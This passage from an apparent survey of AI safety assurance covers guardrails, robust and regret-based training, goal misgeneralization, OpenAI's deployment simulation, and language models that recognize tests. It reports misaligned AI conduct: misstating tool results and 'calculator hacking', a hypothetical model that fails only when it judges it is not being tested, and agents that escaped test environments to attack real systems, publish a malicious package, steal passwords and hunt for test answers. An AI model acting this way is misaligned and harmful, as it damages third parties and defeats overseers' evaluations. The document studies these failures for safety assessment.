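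The agent also catches up with its best mentor at a proven rate, but the constants are very large. With L = 999, the bound on the total squared shortfall only becomes better than the trivial bound after about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. The agent also can't be computed exactly, and it avoids beneficial novelty as well as harm.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that, in MDPs where some mistakes are permanent, an agent with a mentor can avoid catastrophe and still earn high reward, with an average shortfall that tends to zero. Earlier work with mentors had not achieved this for large or infinite sets of states.

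LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, is developing a guardrail based on a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that the guardrail estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. The guardrail can also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, because its estimates for them may be unreliable.

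*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) returns to averaging. A trained predictor approximates the posterior average, and the guardrail withholds an output if it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds with no output. The threshold includes a margin for approximation errors. But the paper defines safety relative to the posterior, not the real world, so even a predictor that matched the posterior exactly could estimate a 3.1% risk from direct deletion for a customer whose true risk is 30%.

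The 2026 paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The theorem groups predictors by training score. The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group.

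Nobody can compute either number directly in practice. The paper suggests that R is tiny, using the example of a mental-health chatbot that causes severe harm only if the predictor makes 10,000 separate errors. If the errors are independent and each has a probability of 1%, the probability that they all occur is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single blind spot could cause all the errors together, as one flaw made every attempt succeed in Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' example. LawZero states in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument alone doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or larger agents built on the predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions.

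### From one action to a whole run

A limit on each action doesn't by itself make a run safe, because many small risks can add up. The 2026 paper therefore has to assume that the risk over a whole deployment is acceptable, even with a perfect posterior. For the 2024 guardrail that keeps a set of theories, a short calculation gives a limit for a whole run. Suppose the guardrail allows only actions with an estimated harm probability of at most C, and the agent takes at most n actions. Harm requires either that the guardrail drops the true theory at some point or that an action causes harm while the true theory is still in the set. So:

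probability of harm in a run ≤ δ + n × C

With δ = 0.5%, C = 0.02% and 25 actions, the limit is 1%. If α is 0.0002, this limit holds in every listed environment with a prior weight above 4%. Those environments include all three of the company's original kinds of system. The agent must also have a safe way to stop when the guardrail blocks everything.

This is a worst-case guarantee for those environments, and the company can give it without measuring the agent's value in any of them. It also covers learned policies, because the argument about inverses holds for any policy. Unlike the card player who kept every possible prior, the guardrail becomes less restrictive as evidence accumulates, because theories drop out of the set once their posterior is low enough.

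The guarantee may still leave little that the agent can do on its own. In the folder example, even with a working nightly backup, each deletion carries a 0.1% risk, five times the limit of 0.02%, so the guardrail would have to pass every deletion to a human.

A company could set the threshold from a sample of labeled tool calls instead of a posterior. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that this can give an averaged guarantee if the process generating the calls stays the same. But blocking a call can change what the agent tries next, so records of an agent running without a guardrail may not show how well the guardrail will work. The bound for dependent observations allows for such reactions, provided the theories correctly describe how the system responds.

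The main obstacle is computation. For realistic lists of theories, the guardrail would need a neural network to approximate the posterior, and finding the theories to keep is even harder. Bengio and colleagues (2024) list the effect of errors in these approximations as an open problem, including the possibility that the agent learns to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

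## Training experiments with random and worst-case environments

Training can make an agent better at its work, whereas a guardrail can only stop it when it is about to do harm. In reinforcement learning, a program runs the agent in simulated environments and adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The developer can draw these environments at random, which trains the agent for average reward, or search for ones where it does badly, which trains it for the worst case. Most of the experiments below measure reward rather than the probability of avoiding harm.

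### Training for a single environment

The simplest choice is to train in one simulated environment and hope that the real one is similar. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that the resulting policy can do about as badly as an arbitrary one when the environment differs. Their example has two places, here called home and away. If each step's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the previous step's, going from home to away gives a reward of −1. In environment 1, the agent can then stay away and get a reward of 1 at every step, while in environment 2 the same action gives a reward of 1 but sends the agent home.

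| Policy | Total reward, environment 1 | Total reward, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always go | 98 | −0.50 |
| Never go | 0 | 0 |
| Go once, stay home if sent back | 98 | −0.01 |

Always going is optimal in environment 1, and never going has the best worst-case reward. In the theorem, the gap between the two policies' worst-case rewards grows as later steps count for more, in proportion to the largest total reward any policy could earn. That maximum is 100 here and the gap is only 0.5, but an agent that avoids the gap by never going gives up a reward of 98 in environment 1.

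The last row of the table, added to the paper's example, shows an agent that remembers its first trip. It therefore knows which environment it is in and gets nearly the best result in both. Panaganti and Kalathil consider only policies that depend only on the current state. Their two environments differ in a single transition, but that transition is completely different in each, so the theorem doesn't prove that a slightly inaccurate simulator is dangerous.

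Their experiments do show a gradual effect. In one, a gambler bets on coin tosses until reaching $100 or losing everything. A policy computed for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time won far less often as that probability fell. A policy computed for the worst case within a set distance of the original model performed consistently better under this change.

### Random, adversarial and regret-based training

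*Domain randomization* trains an agent in many environments. Before each run, the program draws settings such as wall positions or friction from a fixed distribution. It then runs the agent and adjusts the agent's weights to raise the reward. Training aims to maximize the average reward over that distribution, which acts as a prior.

In *adversarial training*, the agent is trained to maximize its worst-case reward. A second network, the adversary, chooses the environment's settings and earns reward when the agent does badly. In a maze game, however, the adversary can keep the agent's reward low by walling off the goal. The agent then scores zero whatever it does, so it learns nothing.

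In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) treated both methods as answers to one problem, which they named *unsupervised environment design*. The developer specifies which settings may vary, and a program decides which combinations to train on. They matched domain randomization to the decision-theory rule of giving every possibility equal weight, and adversarial training to Wald's worst-case rule. Their own method, PAIRED, aims for minimax regret. An unsolvable maze has a regret of zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building one.

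PAIRED trains three networks: the agent that the developer wants, a rival agent, and the adversary. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the rival's best reward minus the agent's average reward.
4. Training rewards the adversary and the rival for high regret, and the agent for low regret.

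Because quick solutions earn more reward, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the rival can solve and the agent can't. The mazes therefore become harder as the agent improves.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents in mazes designed by hand, which were not part of training. They trained each method five times and gave each resulting agent ten attempts per maze. These are the success rates in two of the hardest:

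| Training method | Target | "Labyrinth" | "Maze" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Average reward | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | Worst-case reward | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | Worst-case regret | 40% | 18% |

All three methods did well in simple test environments with few obstacles. PAIRED did better than the other two only in the hard mazes, where its agents still failed in most attempts.

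A second experiment used a simulated one-legged robot, with an adversary that applied forces to its joints. For the first 300 rounds of training, a gradually loosening limit kept the adversary weaker than the robot. Once the limit was gone, the worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task possible, and the robot trained against it performed better with new masses and levels of friction.

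### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can also fail in a new environment by competently pursuing the wrong goal. This failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, happens when the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied it with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns the same reward as going to the cheese.

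Suppose the cheese is somewhere other than the corner in a share α of the training mazes, and the reward in each maze is between 0 and 1. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner loses at most α on average. If training stops once the mouse is within ε of the best average reward, the corner-seeking mouse passes when α is no larger than ε. It may then fail every time for a customer whose cheese is elsewhere. This is the earlier limit on failure in one environment, ε divided by its weight, applied to training. The theorem proves that this outcome is possible but doesn't show that training will produce it.

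Regret-based training rules it out, at least in theory. The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can be optimal, with zero regret, in every maze. A mouse whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible therefore has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and comes within ε of the best average for any mix of mazes. Conversely, a mouse that comes within ε of the best average for every mix has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

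Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three games. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the mouse may learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training mazes but plentiful in the test mazes, where a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting too many. The share of training mazes that separated the two goals ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs at zero and 100%. Each test used 256 mazes of the kind that was rare in training.

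They compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods. The first, *robust prioritized level replay*, stores a fixed number of mazes. In some rounds it draws new mazes from the training mix and only estimates the mouse's regret in them. In others it trains the mouse on stored mazes and updates its regret estimates for them. It keeps the mazes with the highest estimated regret. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the mazes it has just used, such as adding a wall, and stores the edited mazes if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiment, these edits never moved the cheese.

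Both methods need an estimate of regret. The practical estimate is the highest reward ever achieved in a maze minus the current mouse's average reward there. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is feasible in small mazes.

In the corner and key games, domain randomization taught the mouse the right goal only when at least about 10% of training mazes separated the goals. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1% in the corner game. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, including 1 in 100,000. In the dish game, 200 million steps of training with most regret-based methods did more to keep the mouse from learning the wrong goal than 1.5 billion steps with domain randomization.

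These test scores are averages, which can hide failures. Another test kept the walls and the mouse's starting point the same but placed the cheese in 122 different positions. Some policies had blind spots, positions where they did badly although they succeeded elsewhere in the maze. These failures were rarer with better training methods and more varied training mazes.

Training for the worst-case reward did much worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the regret-based methods to store the mazes where the mouse earned least. For most training mixes in the corner game, around 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with cheese in the corner. The trained mice performed poorly even in ordinary mazes.

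### How regret training can stall

The guarantee for regret-based training applies to a policy close to the minimax-regret optimum, and training may not find such a policy. Dennis and colleagues proved that PAIRED's agent minimizes its worst-case regret if all three networks reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the rival jointly respond to the agent as well as they can. They acknowledge that training several networks against one another doesn't always converge.

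A poor estimate of regret can cause training to miss the environments where regret is high. In the key game, a mouse is unlikely to score highly by chance when chests are rare, so the highest recorded reward is well below the best possible. An estimate based on that recorded reward is therefore too low in mazes the mouse plays badly. ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used this estimate. PAIRED has a similar weakness, because it estimates zero regret for a solvable maze that neither of its agents solves.

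Even exact regret can be a poor guide if the agent can't tell which environment it is in. Suppose an agent faces Raskin's one-move problem in environments 1 and 2, and an unrelated task in environment 3. It can recognize environment 3 and could always succeed there, but currently fails 40% of the time.

In the first two environments, the agent can do no better than toss a coin, which leaves a regret of 0.5 in each. Regret in environment 3 is lower, at 0.4, so the adversary chooses the first two and the agent never trains on the only task it could improve at. Training still meets its objective, because the agent's worst-case regret is already as low as possible.

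Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to such cases by adding a term for unavoidable regret. In this example the term is 0.5, so the guarantee for environment 3 allows the agent to fail half the time. They suggest a remedy based on work by Beukman and colleagues (2024), who called the problem *regret stagnation*. Once the worst regret is as low as possible, training should then reduce regret elsewhere without raising the worst regret. The problem matters for the file agent because its environment is hidden from the start, whereas the mouse can see its maze.

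### Robots with uncertain dynamics

In robotics, the hidden features are usually physical, such as a payload's mass. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, trained simulated robots with a method called RAPO that lies between averaging and the worst case. It keeps a collection of simulators with different physical settings and repeats these steps:

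1. Run the robot in the standard simulator and record what happens.
2. For each recorded action, estimate the robot's future reward pessimistically, giving extra weight to the next states from which it would do badly. A second network predicts how much extra weight to give.
3. Adjust the robot's policy using these estimates.
4. Shift weight towards the simulators where the robot is doing badly.

In the last step, each simulator's new weight is proportional to its original weight times e^(−βh), where h is the robot's estimated future reward in that simulator. Suppose three simulators start with equal weights and have h values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 5, their new weights are about 10%, 16% and 74%. If β is 0, the weights don't change and the method averages over simulators. As β grows, the weight concentrates on the simulator with the lowest h.

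RAPO sets β to keep the weights within a chosen distance of the original ones. This step is therefore a form of Γ-minimax, which takes the worst average over a set of priors. The pessimism in step 2 protects against an opponent who can change the dynamics separately for each state and action, as in a rectangular robust MDP.

The main test used a simulated two-legged walker. Kim and Sreenath varied its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO earned about as much reward as PPO, a standard training algorithm used without any protection. Outside that range, PPO's reward collapsed, and domain randomization slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. RAPO's reward fell only modestly, although it needed more computation per training step.

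In a harder task, a simulated drone had to move a payload hanging from a cable along a set path. Training used payloads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The test outside this range used a 0.5 kg payload, a 1 m cable and stronger random disturbances. The table gives the typical distance between the payload and its path. EPOpt trains on the worst of the sampled simulators, and RARL trains against an adversary that disturbs the robot.

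| Method | Error inside training range | Error outside it | Crashes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

PPO was the most accurate method inside the training range and the worst outside it, so a developer who tested only inside that range would have chosen the wrong method. Training on hard cases did not guarantee safety, since EPOpt and RARL both crashed more often than domain randomization. The errors exclude flights that crashed, which makes the methods that crashed most look more accurate than they were.

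The crash rates are rough estimates. Kim and Sreenath report 20 flights per method, but 20 flights cannot produce a crash rate of 12% or 16%. A drone with a true crash rate of 12% would complete 20 flights without a crash about 8% of the time. RAPO's 20 flights without a crash support an upper limit of about 14% on its true crash rate at 95% confidence, and only for this combination of payload, cable and disturbances.

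### Why finding bad environments doesn't certify an agent

A search for hard environments can also test a finished agent. If the search finds an environment where the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the agent's worst-case success rate is at most 70%. It could be much lower, because the search may have missed a worse environment. The search therefore doesn't provide the lower bound that a safety certificate needs. A search that finds no serious problem is weak evidence of safety unless the developer can show that it would have found any that existed.

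Kim and Sreenath make a related criticism, that training on a finite set of simulators can miss a worst case that lies between them. They argue that RAPO's mathematics protects against a whole range of models. But RAPO's simulators are deterministic, and its distance limit excludes outcomes that none of them can produce. The walker did well outside the training range in experiments, but this argument doesn't guarantee that result.

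Their tests of the walker also omit most combinations of settings. They vary four features one at a time, with 11 settings each, which gives 41 different environments. All combinations would give 14,641, including a heavy walker with weak motors on a slippery floor. The most extreme setting isn't always the hardest. RAPO's walker sometimes earned more at 0.5 times the normal inertia than at 0.6 times, so a developer who tested only the ends of the range could miss the worst case.

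A developer could bound the agent's value between tested settings by proving a limit on how fast that value changes with the setting. If moving a setting by 0.1 changes the value by at most 0.02, then the value anywhere between two test points 0.1 apart is at most 0.01 below the lower of the two. Without such a proof, testing a finer grid makes a hidden failure less likely but doesn't rule one out.

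The bad environments that a search finds also need retesting. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in each of 1,000 environments and the developer runs it 20 times in each. Some will show success rates of 70% or lower by chance. Using the lowest score as the estimate exaggerates the danger, so the developer should run the agent again in that environment and use only the new runs.

### Applying the results to language-model agents

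These experiments used small networks in simulated mazes and robots, and none tested a language model. Because their setup was simple, Abdel Sadek and colleagues could change the share of informative mazes while keeping the rest of the training the same, and they could calculate the best possible reward. This gives them good evidence that the agents learned the wrong goal because informative mazes were rare. Investigators can seldom run such a comparison on a commercial language model.

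The arithmetic behind goal misgeneralization applies to any agent trained for its average reward, including the file agent. But the thresholds of 1% and 10% varied between two similar maze games, so there is no reason to expect them to hold for a language model.

To use regret-based training, the company would need a simulator that can produce the dangerous environments and a reward that is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both. When the training mix contained no mazes that separated the two goals, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. The company can set up test machines with nightly, weekly or no backups, but the agent will never train on a machine with a mirrored backup if nobody thinks of one and no edit to a test machine can produce one.

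The company would also need to know the best possible result on each machine. This is easy for safety alone, because the agent can always hand control to a human. Perfect safety is then possible on every machine, so regret equals the probability of harm, and training for regret has the same target as training for the worst case. But an agent that hands over every task also meets that target, so the company has to reward finished work as well. Some customers' tasks will be impossible, and a worst-case adversary can fill training with them. To avoid this, the company must distinguish impossible tasks from ones the agent has not yet learned, which was the difficulty in the key game.

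## Forecasts and failures in deployed language models

None of those training experiments used a language model, but companies that run chatbots have records of how customers use them. A developer who draws test cases from these records is treating past use as a prior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

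### Replaying real conversations

Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another language model label every reply, using fixed instructions, and count the misbehavior in each category.
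5. After release, label real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Each conversation opening acts as an environment whose prior weight is its share of past traffic. The share of bad replies is then an estimate of the new model's average failure rate.

The study covered 20 categories of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. The categories included forbidden content, such as help with violent crime, and forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so these uses have no weight in the forecasts.

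Williams and colleagues compared simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Thirteen rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where neither the old model nor the new one failed on any prompt, so there was no change from which to predict a direction. Difficult prompts are good for finding failures, but how often a model fails on them depends on who chose them, and customers send a different mix.

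The forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the last of the four models, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing the previous model's rates as the forecast.

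### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this simple forecast for GPT-5.4. They fixed their final predictions after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the hypothesis failed. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

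| Misbehavior | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting facts as true despite reasoning that they are not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's biggest success is in the first row, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The second row nearly cancels that success in the overall score. Simulation generally did better when a rate changed a lot. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this pattern to decide when to trust the forecast, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot.

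In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate of this behavior was 21 times too low. A developer who had set a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have approved the model, although its actual rate was more than three times that limit. A larger sample would not have helped, because the error came mainly from the simulation.

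Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error by having GPT-5.4 replay openings from its own real conversations. Because the traffic matched real use, any difference in the misbehavior rate had to come from the simulation. They then compared these replays with GPT-5.4's replies to openings from the previous model's conversations, so that only the traffic differed. The change in traffic alone caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. The largest errors came from the simulation, probably because it generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses. The researchers have since fixed this.

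The earlier bounds for a wrong prior account for errors in the prior weights caused by changes in traffic, but not for errors in the failure rates caused by a poor simulation.

Traffic also varied while the same model stayed in service, so the stable pattern of use that reliability assessors rely on was missing. For the typical category, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week within one model's release than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

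### Failures too rare to find

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. They concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. The calculation assumes that their search finds any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. A kind with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The chance of missing at least one of ten such kinds is therefore at most 5%.

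There is little evidence for the first assumption. The search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, but this is only one behavior, and a fairly common one.

A failure rate below the threshold can still be serious for some customers. If all the failures fall on a group with 0.1% of the traffic, up to 2.9% of that group's replies could be bad. If the group has only 0.002% of the traffic, all of its replies could be bad. A simulation can also miss rare catastrophes. One million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. That would help only if past conversations contain whatever triggers the failure.

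### Simulating an agent's tools

The file agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot, because the result of each command depends on the customer's system. Running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls, and read-only network services.

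The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex. A judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them; random guessing would give 50%. The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge, so another judge might do better. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions this way, its rates of misbehavior were similar to the real ones.

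If nobody has recorded what a mirrored backup does after a deletion, the simulator's reply to the file agent may look realistic but be wrong. For example, a message saying that the file is safe would hide the agent's mistake.

Outside auditors also can't see a company's logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their chatbot forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. An auditor could use such forecasts to spot large differences between models, but not to check whether a model meets a limit such as 0.1%.

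### Certificates moved to a new environment

A forecast that is wrong by a factor of 2.5 may still be useful, but a statistical certificate can fail completely when the environment changes. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) reports such a failure for language models that sort computer network traffic into normal activity and four kinds of attack.

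The certificate came from *conformal prediction*, a method in which the model gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The tester uses examples with known labels to choose the minimum probability a label needs to be included in the set. If new traffic comes from the same source as the examples, the set contains the correct label with at least the chosen probability, here 90%, however good or bad the model is.

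Li calibrated six models on one dataset and ran them on another, in both directions, with 2,000 samples in each of the 12 tests. None of the prediction sets contained the correct label, even though in two of the tests the label that the model rated most probable was correct more than 77% of the time. The sets failed because the models had assigned very high probabilities to their answers on familiar traffic, so calibration set the threshold for including a label too high for the new traffic. One model had to give a label a probability of at least 98.8% to include it in a set, but on the new traffic it never gave the correct label more than 86.6%.

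An operator can detect this failure from the sets, though not from the threshold, because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, and seeing that does not require knowing the correct labels. The consequences depend on how the system treats an empty set. If it calls a human analyst, the agent becomes useless but does no harm. If it acts on the most probable label anyway, it is wrong in 22% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

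*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similar drop in medicine. On the dataset used to build them, four of five models for predicting chronic kidney disease met the target of including the right answer in their prediction sets 90% of the time. On a different group of patients, every model's sets included it less than 25% of the time.

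Both certificates were averages over one source of data and gave no weight to the new source. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove weaker guarantees that still hold when the data change by no more than a known amount. Their method needs larger prediction sets, and someone still has to justify the limit on the change. As with vehicle software, replacing the language model inside an agent also calls for new estimates from new runs, as Bensalem, Dong and colleagues point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026).

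### Models that recognize tests

Even a test with the right tasks in the right proportions can mislead if the model can distinguish it from deployment. Suppose every customer system has a laboratory copy. A policy that can distinguish the copies from the live systems could be safe on every copy and fail on every live system. Its average and worst-case values over the copies would both be 1, and neither would reflect the failure, because the live systems are not on the list of environments. This can happen without deception, since the model may have learned habits that suit tidy, exam-like tasks.

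Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. A hypothetical model could use these judgments to decide how to behave, never failing when it classified its situation as a test and failing 10% of the time otherwise.

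- Failure rate in tests: 1.1% × 10% = 0.11%
- Failure rate in real use: 94.6% × 10% = 9.5%

The real rate is 86 times the measured one, and if the model recognized every test, the measured rate would be zero. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves this way, but the calculation shows how far a measured rate could be from the real one.

Deployment simulation reduces this problem because its conversations begin with real users. GPT-5.2 labeled at most about 14% of the simulated conversations as tests, which is 2.6 times the share for real conversations. At that share, the imaginary model would fail in at least 8.6% of simulated conversations, so the real rate would be at most 1.1 times the measured one.

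This result comes from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, but before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that how much a transcript looks like a test depends on which model wrote it, and that regenerating up to the last nine messages doesn't remove the effect. The older model's style could therefore still affect how realistic a simulation looks.

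*EvalDetectBench*, a joint project of LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than that developer's older ones. The scores measure how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. They don't show how often it considers the question unprompted, or whether it acts on the answer.

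Smaller open models are worse at telling evaluations from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them and found that 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. Some models only recognized the format of exam questions, and their scores fell to about chance when real requests came in the same format.

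Nayan and colleagues also tested whether the description of a situation changes what a model does. Across 35 models, describing a harmful request as real lowered the compliance rate by about six percentage points on average, and announcing that a grader would assess the reply lowered it by about five. Calling the request hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in one model. But models that were good at spotting tests were not consistently the ones that changed their behavior in other experiments, so a developer can't use a model's detection score to correct its safety score.

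Reading a model's output for signs that it suspects a test isn't a reliable check. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that six open models all had internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones, but at least 93.9% of their answers to test prompts gave no hint of this distinction. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

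### Agents that mistook the real internet for a test

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases of the opposite mistake, in which its models attacked real computers during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. According to Fortune (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Each began with a standard hacking exercise in which Claude had to retrieve hidden information from another machine. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

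In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The Decoder reports that the package was available for about an hour and that 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's stolen passwords to get into more systems. In its reasoning, the model had first concluded that publishing the package was "NOT okay", but it then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed the year 2026.

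Confusion about whether the systems were real was only part of the cause. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that they were and ran Mythos 5 again. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

OpenAI's first case is also from July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an agent used an unknown flaw in its test environment to reach the internet. Over five days, it broke into several outside computers and then into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

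By September 26, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organizations about "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* describes one affected group. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It had rated two of them "critical", but *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company took months to discover or disclose them.

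The testers had planned for closed networks. Their list of environments did not include a network that the instructions described as closed but that was connected to the internet. Deployment simulation would probably have missed this case too, because past conversations with customers contain few such accidents and the main forecasts left out coding agents.

### Why incident reports don't give a failure rate

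One confirmed incident disproves a claim that an agent never attacks real systems. Estimating how often it attacks them requires knowing how many opportunities it had, and the reports don't include that number.

Anthropic's incident rate depends heavily on what is counted. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. The company later searched far more widely and found a fourth. With the total given in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the rate would be less than 1 in 100 million, about 2,500 times lower. Neither rate measures the risk to a customer, because all four incidents came from exercises built by the same partner, in which the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Estimating how often the models attack real systems when they can reach them would require knowing how many hacking exercises had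 a live connection by mistake. If there were ten such exercises, four incidents would be a rate of 40%, but if there were 10,000, the rate would be 0.04%.

The number of incidents depends on how an incident is defined. One of Anthropic's four cases covers four separate runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website. OpenAI's figure of 100 is the number of organizations that received a warning, and one agent may have contacted many of them.

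Some incidents are also missing from the companies' totals. Nolan (2026) reports that outside researchers traced OpenAI's agents to at least 12 more websites (*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*). Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) described further attacks that the company had not disclosed, including some on Australian government sites (*Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). A company that searches harder will report more incidents, so the totals can't show whose agents are safer. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff, which may make Anthropic's count more complete.

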